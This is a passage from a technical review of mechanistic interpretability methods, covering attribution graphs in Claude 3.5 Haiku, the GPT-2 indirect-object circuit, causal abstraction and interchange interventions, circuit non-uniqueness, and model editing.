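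The cutoff also determines how much evidence a claim needs, because a success rate close to the cutoff takes more trials to verify. The claim that two heads are enough in the model with seed 21 has a success rate of 96.3%, well above 90%. The theoretical minimum for testing it at α = 0.05 is about 106 trials, and the test that He and colleagues used typically took 528. The claim that three heads are enough in GPT-2 small has a success rate of 90.5%, so the minimum is roughly 20,000 trials, and the test took about 94,000. Researchers usually estimate the success rate from a batch of prompts instead. With 100 prompts, that method accepted claims 38% of the time when the true success rate was half a percentage point below the cutoff.

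He and colleagues then tested claims of this kind on seven chat models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They first recorded each claim and how much testing they expected it to take. They confirmed 220 of the 223 claims. To recall the capital of a country, the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters needs exactly two heads at the 90% cutoff, while the models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters need exactly three. Showing that a given set of heads is enough took as few as 100 trials, but ruling out every smaller set took over 100,000, because the test had to cover all pairs of heads.

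These results show that equally accurate models can differ in how many components carry an answer, but not that the models run different algorithms. Two heads in one model may perform the same computation as three in another, just as 154 neurons and 254 neurons can both add angles. The swaps in the language models also cover only the last token, so they don't show how computation at earlier tokens determined which name or capital was correct.

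## What can component scores show in a language model that input scores cannot?

Input scores can only be assigned to things in the input, but a computation may depend on quantities that aren't there. A person who completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" would probably have thought of Texas first. The prompt doesn't mention Texas, so even accurate token scores include no entry for it.

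A component can get a score even when it represents something the prompt doesn't mention. The best-known examples come from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built attribution graphs from a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million learned features, labeled the features by reading texts that activate them, and grouped features with related meanings by hand.

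### The state that contains Dallas

The definition of a token score implies that "Dallas" and "capital" should score highly in this prompt, because changing either word should change the answer. That would be true whether the model first works out the state or has simply memorized "Austin" as the continuation of sentences like this one, so high scores for these words would not show which the model does.

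Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both strategies in Haiku. Along one path in the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut from the prompt to the answer.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening on Haiku itself. When they inhibited the Dallas features, by setting their activations to a negative multiple of the original values, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. The "say a capital" features, which promote naming a capital, hardly changed. Inhibiting the "capital" features instead weakened the "say a capital" features and left the Texas features largely intact.

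In the most direct test, Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" would give the same answer, but it changes the city as well as the state. Swapping the features changes the state while "Dallas" stays in the prompt, which no edit to the text can do. Similar swaps with places that aren't US states sometimes required a stronger intervention, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into this circuit.

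Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's weights, so outside researchers have to look for the same structure in other models. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) builds graphs for 100 prompts of this form in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, with the state or country as the expected middle step. A second language model labels and groups the features, a task Lindsey and colleagues did by hand. The head swaps by He and colleagues also covered capitals, but finding a head that carries "Austin" to the last token doesn't show whether the model used Texas as a middle step.

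Token scores can credit an intermediate step if the model writes it down. Once a model has written "Dallas is in Texas", "Texas" is part of the input for everything that follows. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) criticizes the usual methods for scoring only the original prompt and discarding the influence of text the model has generated. Its method traces the prompt's influence through that text. But Haiku answered "Austin" without writing any steps, and the steps a model writes may differ from the ones it computes.

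### Two paths to a sum

Haiku's addition shows such a difference. In the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the inputs that matter are the two numbers. If the output to explain is whether the answer is 95, and absent numbers are replaced with random ones, then each number gets a Shapley value of about 0.5 in every model that adds correctly, as with modular addition. These values are the same whether the model carries digits the way children learn to or does something else.

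*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), the companion paper on methods, found that Haiku computes the sum's approximate size and its last digit in parallel. On one path, features for the rough size of each number lead to a feature for sums near 92, and a further path estimates the size more precisely. On another, features for a last digit of 6 and a last digit of 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which works like an entry in a memorized addition table and promotes sums that end in 5. The intermediate results "about 92" and "ends in 5", neither of which is in the prompt, together give 95.

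Ameisen and colleagues also explain why the model needs something like the table entries. Imagine a neuron or transcoder feature that reads two numbers directly and should respond exactly when they add up to 5. Let p(a, b) be the weighted sum of its inputs for the numbers a and b, measured from the threshold above which it responds. Since each number makes a separate contribution to that total,

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

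If the feature responds to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive. At least one term on the right must also be positive, so the feature also responds to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. No single feature of this kind can detect a sum in one step, so detecting one requires an intermediate quantity.

Interventions supported the view that the paths are separate. Inhibiting the features for the last digit 6 left the size path mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98, which ends in 8 like 9 + 9 = 18. By the same logic, inhibiting the features for the last digit 9 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. The researchers could therefore predict which part of the answer would change, but not always its new value.

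When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got 95, it wrote that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features for size and last digit as before. Haiku's explanation describes the schoolbook method, which the model presumably learned from texts about arithmetic.

The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in texts with no addition problem. One was a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, where the model had to predict the year. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the entry for 6 and 9 with the entry for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. A token score could mark the journal's name and the "36", but not 1959, which came from the model's knowledge of the journal.

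Other researchers describe addition in language models differently. Ameisen and colleagues report that Kantamneni and Tegmark started from how models represent numbers and found evidence for a version of the Clock algorithm that uses several moduli at once. Ameisen and colleagues consider the two accounts largely compatible and say their own features show rough and precise versions of that method. But some of their features don't fit it, such as one for numbers that start with 95.

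### A rhyme word before the line exists

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

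Token scores for the final word, "rabbit", could identify "grab it" as the source of the rhyme and "carrot" as a reason for choosing a rabbit. The line break is also a token and might get a high score, but that score wouldn't show that the model represented a particular word there. The limitation is clearer for "like", in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which leads up to a comparison, but "rabbit" can't receive a score because it isn't in the text yet.

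Inhibiting the "rabbit" features changed the middle of the line so that it led up to "habit" instead. Lindsey and colleagues also activated a feature for "green", taken from another poem, at different tokens. Activating it affected the last word only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases.

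They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder has no features for the other words, or the model doesn't always plan. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability research to make falsifiable and reproducible claims, and there is now a more precise test for the claim that a model plans. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes Hanna and Ameisen (2026) as requiring that the model predict the word before writing it, and that this prediction causally affect what it writes. The carrot poem appears to meet both conditions.

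### A pointer to a repeated name

An earlier study, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), traced a computation through attention heads instead of learned features. It examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification, and it is the names task in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model ranked the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time, and the average gap between their logits was 3.56.

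Token scores for that gap would highlight the three names. Without "Mary" there is no correct answer, and if a third name replaces either "John", no name occurs twice. An interaction score could also show that the effect of each "John" depends on the other, but it wouldn't show how the repetition leads the model to write "Mary".

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output with path patching, using activations from sentences with three unrelated names. The table is in the opposite order, from input to output. The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

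| Heads | Where they act | What they attend to | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | second "John" | first "John" | that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Previous-token heads | "went" | first "John" | that "went" follows "John" |
| Induction heads | second "John" | "went" | the same signal as the duplicate-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | final "to" | second "John" | a signal that turns the name-mover heads away from "John" |
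| Name-mover heads | final "to" | mostly "Mary" | a higher logit for the name they attend to |

The S-inhibition heads pass on the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. Within any one sentence, both signals point to the same word, so Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in signals from altered sentences. For example, the original sentence might begin "When Mary and John" and later repeat "John", while the altered sentence begins "When John and Mary". The repeated name is still "John", but it now first occurs where "Mary" stands in the original. If patching in the altered sentence's signal makes the name-mover heads attend less to "Mary" in the original, they must be using the position.

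Both signals mattered, but the position signal mattered more. Together they accounted for all of the average difference between the name-mover heads' attention to "Mary" and to the first "John". Patching a wrong position into the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads reduced the logit gap at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching in a different name at the same position had less than 8% of that effect. The model is thus passing a pointer between heads, which input scores cannot show because they are assigned only to the words in the sentence.

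The full circuit has 26 heads and kept 87% of the logit gap when all other heads were replaced by their averages. This result isn't conclusive, though. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name-mover heads, the gap fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They also tested whether removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model had different effects. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed little difference, but a systematic search found sets whose removal left the circuit's logit gap and the full model's up to 3.09 apart, almost as much as the original gap. The model must therefore use something that the circuit leaves out. Wang and colleagues didn't explain what the MLPs contribute either, although the model can't do the task without those after the first layer.

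The circuit suggested a weakness in the model. If GPT-2 tells the names apart by detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues split the prompt into separate sentences and inserted one like "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives something away. As a control, they used the same prompts with "John had a good day" instead.

| Sentences | Average logit gap | Probability of the correct name | Wrong name ranked higher |
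|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| With an extra "John" | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| With an extra "Mary" | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control rules out the extra sentence as the cause. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the paper's account doesn't cover.

Later results suggest that the details don't carry over directly to other models. GPT-2 medium also has a few heads that strongly affect the answer, but some of them don't attend to the names, and He and colleagues' retrained copies of GPT-2 small needed fewer heads to produce the answer. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small on this task, far below Wang and colleagues' 99.3%. A different criterion or set of prompts could explain the gap, since Wang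 and colleagues only required the correct name to outrank the other one.

### Explaining where heads attend

The crucial step in the names task is that the name-mover heads attend to "Mary" rather than "John". The graphs that Lindsey and colleagues used can't explain this kind of step because they hold the attention weights fixed. Ameisen and colleagues show this with an induction prompt much like the Dursley one: "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" without explaining why the model attended to it. Occlusion could be more informative here, because replacing the first "Aunt" should lower the logit of "Sally", which would at least show that this word matters.

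Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct option.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part four months later. Before softmax, a head's attention score depends on the activations at two positions, the one that is looking (the query) and the one it may look at (the key). If each activation is a sum of learned features, the score splits into one term for every pair:

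attention score = Σ over pairs i, j of aᵢ · bⱼ · (uᵢ · W vⱼ) + terms for constants and errors

Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the query, bⱼ and vⱼ are the activation and direction of a feature at the key, and the matrix W comes from the head's weights. If the query feature has activation 2, the key feature has activation 3, and the bracketed term for the pair is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score.

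For the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads searched both for any name and for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from what these heads could match at "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, so other heads had probably been compensating, as the backup heads do in GPT-2.

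In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to an option because features for a correct answer were active there. Ameisen and colleagues had suspected this but couldn't confirm it with the earlier graphs. The new method also supported an earlier guess about antonyms. When asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), Haiku answers "grand". The original graph showed features for "small" activating features for "large" but didn't explain the reversal. Kamath and colleagues traced it to a limited set of heads that respond to "opposite" features. When they inhibited those features, the model predicted synonyms of "petit".

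The extended graphs only partly explain where a head attends. Softmax makes positions compete for attention, so a full explanation would also cover why the head did not attend elsewhere, and researchers still have to look for such effects by hand. To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoder with sparse autoencoders at every layer, so the edges through MLPs are no longer exact sums and may hold only for the prompt under study.

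### How much do the graphs explain?

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, so they show that a mechanism exists in some contexts but not how common it is. Even in those cases, Lindsey and colleagues think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Part of the rest is in the error nodes. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 features active per token. Ameisen and colleagues also replaced the MLPs in a small 18-layer model with a transcoder, without any corrections. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the prompts. The test was fairly hard because they had excluded prompts on which the original model was more than 80% confident.

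On some prompts, error nodes obscure the whole mechanism. In one, a user hid a request for password-stealing software behind scrambled spelling, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what led to the refusal.

The graphs also normally leave out inactive features, even where the inactivity matters. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher needs to know why these features were off. Ameisen and colleagues found the features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", but this only works if the researcher already suspects what to compare.

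The researchers grouped several features under a label such as "Texas". Individual features are often narrower than the concept of interest. One of the Texas features responds to the state's law and government, which have little to do with Dallas. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active for all of them. Labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues first took a feature for adding 6 and 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5, and noticed the mistake only because they could test the feature on every two-digit addition.

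Some interventions provide stronger evidence than others. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a group of features at once, tried several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. Their procedure also fixes activations up to a certain layer, which guarantees that some effects inside the model will agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as a switch to "Sacramento" or 98.

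More systematic tests found that the graphs predict short-range effects better than long-range ones. The influence of one feature on another in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the error-corrected replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for predicting the effect of a single link, such as Dallas to Texas, than that of a long chain of features.

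## Do component scores identify the algorithm?

Component scores alone do not identify an algorithm. A high score shows that a component mattered for an output, but several accounts of what the component computed may fit the same score. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gap between causal relevance and causal role. For example, patching the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2's names task showed that they mattered, but Wang and colleagues needed further experiments to find that these heads mainly pass on a position.

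### From scores to an algorithm

An algorithm consists of intermediate quantities and the steps between them, so a researcher who starts from scores has to find out what each important component represents. Being able to decode a quantity from the activations isn't enough. Hu and colleagues give an example from human vision, where researchers could decode an object's category from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorized the object.

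The researcher also has to find out how the components depend on one another. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to wait before responding. During the delay, neural activity in both halves of a region of the motor cortex predicted the coming movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, this activity recovered quickly. When they silenced both, it did not recover before the delay ended. Either half can therefore keep the plan for the movement and restore it in the other. Someone who silenced one half at a time, and looked only at the end of the delay, might have given each half a score near zero.

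Finally, the account has to predict the results of interventions on inputs that the researcher did not use to build it. Otherwise it may fit only the original prompts.

### Making the same swap in the algorithm and the network

Causal abstraction is the formal version of this test. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, represent an algorithm as a graph whose nodes are the inputs, the intermediate quantities and the output. Each node after the inputs gets its value from the nodes that feed into it. The researcher proposes which part of the network holds each intermediate quantity, and then makes the same swap in both systems. This is an interchange intervention. For a base input x and a source input x′, it gives

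algorithm's output = f_A(x, with quantity v set to its value on x′)

network's output = f_N(x, with activation h set to its value on x′)

The interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of tested swaps for which the two outputs agree.

In one task that Sutter and colleagues use, the network receives four objects and must determine whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. Suppose the proposed algorithm computes the truth value of each statement separately and then compares the two values.

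| Run of the algorithm | First two equal? | Last two equal? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input: A, A, B, C | yes | no | no |
| Source input: D, E, F, F | no | yes | no |
| Base input, with the first statement's value from the source | no | no | yes |

The algorithm predicts that the swap changes the output to "yes", although both inputs give "no" in a normal run. If the swapped activation only held the network's final answer, the output would stay at "no". Ordinary activation patching measures how far the output moves, whereas this test checks whether it moves to the value a particular algorithm predicts. Replacing Texas features with California features in Haiku was an informal test of this kind, because a model that looks up the capital of whichever state is represented should answer "Sacramento".

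A layer can encode an intermediate quantity in neurons that also encode other things. Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues, therefore uses an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the layer's activations into new coordinates. The method swaps some of these coordinates between two runs and converts the result back into activations. It trains the map to make the network's outputs after these swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible, then tests the map on new pairs of inputs. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, in effect rotations, because they assume that networks store information along directions. A rotation could isolate the Clock's circle, for instance, because a circle lies in a plane.

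### How many explanations pass?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like these leave only one explanation. They trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. One network, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, computed "exclusive or" perfectly.

They first worked from circuits to algorithms. They tested every possible circuit as a network of its own, and 85 gave the correct answer on all the test data. They then searched each of these for interpretations, which are ways to read every neuron's activations as 0 or 1 so that the neuron acts as a logic gate on the neurons before it. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

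An invented example shows how one circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose a circuit computes "exclusive or" using two neurons that both output the sum of the inputs, which is 0, 1, 1 or 2 for the four possible input pairs. If 1 and 2 count as "on", a neuron is an OR gate. If only 2 counts as "on", it is an AND gate. "Exclusive or" is true when OR is true and AND is false, so one can call either neuron OR and the other AND. Both interpretations predict the circuit's output correctly on every input.

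Méloux and colleagues then worked in the other direction, from algorithms to locations in the network. They took two algorithms for "exclusive or" and searched for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values. Both algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. The search found 159 mappings with this accuracy between the two algorithms and the network, so even the stricter causal test did not determine which algorithm the network ran or where.

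Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanations. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of one circuit.

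The totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because the same algorithm in different neurons counts as a separate explanation. "Exclusive or" also has only four distinct inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so few observations could rule an explanation out. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations for each gate fell as they added gates, up to about four. They suggest that a network trained on more tasks uses its neurons more efficiently. Large language models perform many tasks, but nobody has shown that this reduces the explanations to one.

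Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would help, since it is hard to justify rejecting a quite different one because it uses one more neuron. They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Several explanations may serve equally well for predicting or controlling a network, but someone who wants to know which steps the network takes needs a way to choose between them.

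### Different circuits in the same language model

Researchers can't list every explanation of a language model, but they can extract a circuit repeatedly and compare the results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does this with five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. In the copying task, each prompt had five random words, a sixth word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and the model had to continue with the sixth.

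Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied how common the words were in the training data. They used four frequency bands and a control condition with words from all four. With ACDC, which deletes edges one at a time, they extracted three circuits per condition from each model, 75 in all. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, which might suggest that the models process rare and common words differently.

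To test this, they took the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. If the added edges did something that only that band required, they should help mainly with words from that band. The table gives the overlap (shared edges divided by distinct edges in the two circuits) and the gain in accuracy from the added edges, as a fraction of all prompts.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Gain on the edges' own band | Gain on the other bands |
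|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

The edges helped almost as much on the other bands. The small remaining advantage disappeared when Makou and colleagues replaced the removed activations with zeros instead of activations from a corrupted prompt.

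The proposed explanation is that the models contain redundant routes. If either of two edges can carry the same signal, ACDC can delete one without much effect, but then it has to keep the other. Slight differences between the prompts can decide which one it keeps. Even circuits from the same band varied a lot for this reason. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three extractions from a band, yet the circuits performed about equally well on one another's test prompts.

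Makou and colleagues describe a single mechanism because the circuits also share a core. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of a full circuit's accuracy. This core included the heads expected from earlier work on copying. In the largest model, all 25 heads that attended from the final position to the word to be copied were connected by edges found in every condition.

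They also checked that their method could detect two mechanisms where two exist. They trained small transformers on a task in which the first token told the model either to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorized table. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorized answers on MLPs. Circuits for different rules overlapped much less than circuits for the same rule (0.211 against 0.789), and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

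Equal accuracy is evidence only about what a circuit outputs, and two circuits could reach the same output by different steps. Makou and colleagues also ran an interchange test, moving activations at the final position between prompts from different bands. The output followed the swapped activation equally well within and between bands. However, the swap worked best late in the models, for example at layer 23 of 24 in the 410-million-parameter model. By that point the activation may already contain the answer, so the test provides little evidence about how the model computed it. The shared core with its copying heads is better evidence of a common mechanism.

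The study covers edges between whole heads and MLPs, so it could have missed differences between token positions or between learned features. Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues that found such a difference in the names task, where the same name-mover head can carry different signals in differently worded prompts while playing the same overall role. Sharing the same parts may therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient for two circuits to do the same thing.

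How a circuit is tested also affects how complete it appears. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of every component in the circuit, including edges that the search did not select. When Makou and colleagues tested the edges found in every condition this way, accuracy rose by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest. A researcher who relied on this test could mistake a small part of the mechanism for all of it.

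### Maps that make any algorithm fit

Interchange tests also depend on how freely one may choose the alignment map. Sutter and colleagues prove that without limits on the map, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that performs the task, under conditions they consider reasonable:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
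- For every possible output, each layer has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's quantities.

The result holds because a sufficiently complicated map can compute the algorithm itself. Each layer still contains the whole input in some form, so the map can compute any intermediate quantity from the input and place it in the coordinates that the researcher swaps. When the map translates the coordinates back, it can produce an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts, so a perfect score shows only that the map is powerful enough to do this.

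Sutter and colleagues showed experimentally that training can find such maps in practice. They used the names task and an algorithm with one intermediate quantity, whether the names in a sentence follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" is ABBA, so the answer is the first name, Juana. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm matched Pythia models perfectly even when the models' weights were random. The model with 410 million parameters began to show the ability to do the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map was almost perfectly accurate at every step they tested. Linear maps approached that accuracy only once the model had learned the task.

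However, the maps had low interchange intervention accuracy when the training and test sentences had no names in common. Sutter and colleagues call the map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting, and conclude that an alignment should have to work beyond the data used to find it. This is a strong reason to test alignments on inputs that differ in kind from the old ones, since the maps passed on new sentences that reused the same names.

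Another response is to use only linear maps. In its favor, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores an algorithm's variable nonlinearly, though small recurrent networks do so when they learn to repeat sequences. Sutter and colleagues agree that their results make the linear assumption look attractive, but say they can't justify it formally. If a network does store something nonlinearly, a linear map will miss it.

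Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable the researcher is looking for. In one test, a map somewhat more flexible than a rotation made it appear that the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. But rotations failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexible maps.

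Researchers also disagree about whether such swaps reveal pathways that the network normally uses. According to Méloux and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues objected in 2023 that a swap may activate an otherwise dormant pathway. Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanations still allow people to predict and manipulate the network. That is a good defense if the goal is control, but it doesn't establish that the network follows the proposed steps when nobody intervenes.

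These results bear on He and colleagues' condition for settling a claim about a mechanism, which depends on the rival explanations considered. An unrestricted map allows so many rival explanations that a perfect score is no longer evidence against any of them.

### Components that compensate for a loss

Some scores are themselves misleading, because ablating one component changes the behavior of others. One example is the response of backup heads, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect.

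Hu and colleagues add that the amount of compensation varies between inputs. Suppose a head always adds 3 to a logit. If backups replace 2.1 of that on one prompt and 0.6 on another, the head's ablation scores are 0.9 and 2.4. A researcher might conclude that the head functions differently on the two prompts, although only the backups' behavior changed.

Redundancy can hide a mechanism without any such reaction. Makou and colleagues cite a study of Llama-2 7B in which several pathways wrote the answer at the same time, each drawing on a different part of the text. Removing one pathway at a time may leave the answer unchanged.

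An ablation can also exaggerate a component's role by disturbing the parts that receive its output. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region immediately disrupts the song, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song. Hu and colleagues explain that the sudden loss disturbs downstream circuits. A language model has no time to recover this way within a single run.

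Researchers can manage these problems if they don't rely on single ablations. A head with a high direct logit score and a low ablation score probably has backups. A researcher can then remove the head and its suspected backups together, as the experimenters did with the two halves of the mouse cortex, or remove only the head while holding the others at their normal activations. These combined interventions reveal more about how the components are organized than a longer list of individual scores.

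### Dictionaries that divide the same activation differently

A learned feature's score depends on the dictionary it comes from. Sparse autoencoders do not produce a unique set of features, as Hu and colleagues point out, and two dictionaries may break the same activation into different features.

In an invented example, an activation vector is (3, 1) and the output rises by 1 for each unit of either entry, so the activation contributes 4 to the output. Dictionary P has a feature for Texas with direction (1, 0) and a feature for cities with direction (0, 1). Dictionary Q has the same Texas feature but replaces the cities feature with one for Texan cities, with direction (1, 1).

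| | How the dictionary writes (3, 1) | Score of "Texas" | Score of the other feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary P | 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Dictionary Q | 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

Both dictionaries reproduce the activation exactly, and both sets of scores add up to 4. But "Texas" scores 3 with P and 2 with Q, although its direction, the activation and the rest of the network are the same. A researcher using P would report that the model relies mainly on the state, while to one using Q, the state and the Texan city would appear equally important.

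Removing both features has the same effect in either dictionary, because together they cover the same plane. Real dictionaries seem to behave similarly. According to Hu and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues found in 2026 that individual features may be unstable across separately trained autoencoders while the subspaces they occupy are reproducible. Findings about groups of related features are therefore probably more reliable than findings about single features. Lindsey and colleagues mostly intervened on groups, which may make their results less dependent on the particular transcoder. Makou and colleagues leave open whether circuits made of learned features vary between extractions as much as circuits made of heads and MLPs do.

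### Editing as a practical test

Many researchers check a claim about where a model handles something by editing the model there and seeing whether its behavior changes as expected. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that importance scores from causal tracing did not predict which layers were best to edit when changing a fact that a language model had memorized. Causal tracing is a form of denoising introduced by Meng and colleagues. The researcher corrupts the words that name the subject of a fact, restores the clean activations at one layer and measures how far the correct answer recovers. If high scores showed where the model stores the fact, changing the weights at those layers should have been the best way to make the model state a different one.

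A successful edit in the suggested place is therefore only weak evidence that the model stores the fact there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* points out that such an edit does not show whether edits work better where the scores are higher, whether it is necessary to edit that component, or whether it is the best one to edit.

Causal tracing can be defended as a measure of which activations can restore a fact when the model runs with its existing weights. An edit instead adds new information, and because every layer writes to the same residual stream, a change in one layer may override what the others contribute. The mismatch shows that the importance of the traced activations is a poor guide to where an edit will succeed, but not that those activations were unimportant.

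Marks and colleagues used component scores for a different kind of edit, with better results. Their classifier predicted people's professions from short biographies. Profession and gender were correlated in its training examples, and the classifier had come to rely on gender. Marks and colleagues scored learned features by their effect on the classifier, inspected the highest-scoring ones and ablated those that seemed to concern gender instead of profession. After this, the classifier no longer relied on gender.

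The scores reduced the number of features to inspect, but choosing which ones to remove depended on what they represented, because features for gender and features for profession both affected the output. The task was also easier in one respect than replacing a fact, because removing a cue only requires finding the features that carry it, whereas the rest of the model has to process a new fact correctly.

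The edit is good evidence that the classifier used the ablated features. As with edits to facts, however, another set of features, perhaps from another dictionary, might have worked as well. Removing the cue also doesn't show how the classifier gets from the remaining features to a profession. To establish that, a researcher would have to propose the intermediate quantities and test them with swaps, preferably on biographies unlike those used to find the features.
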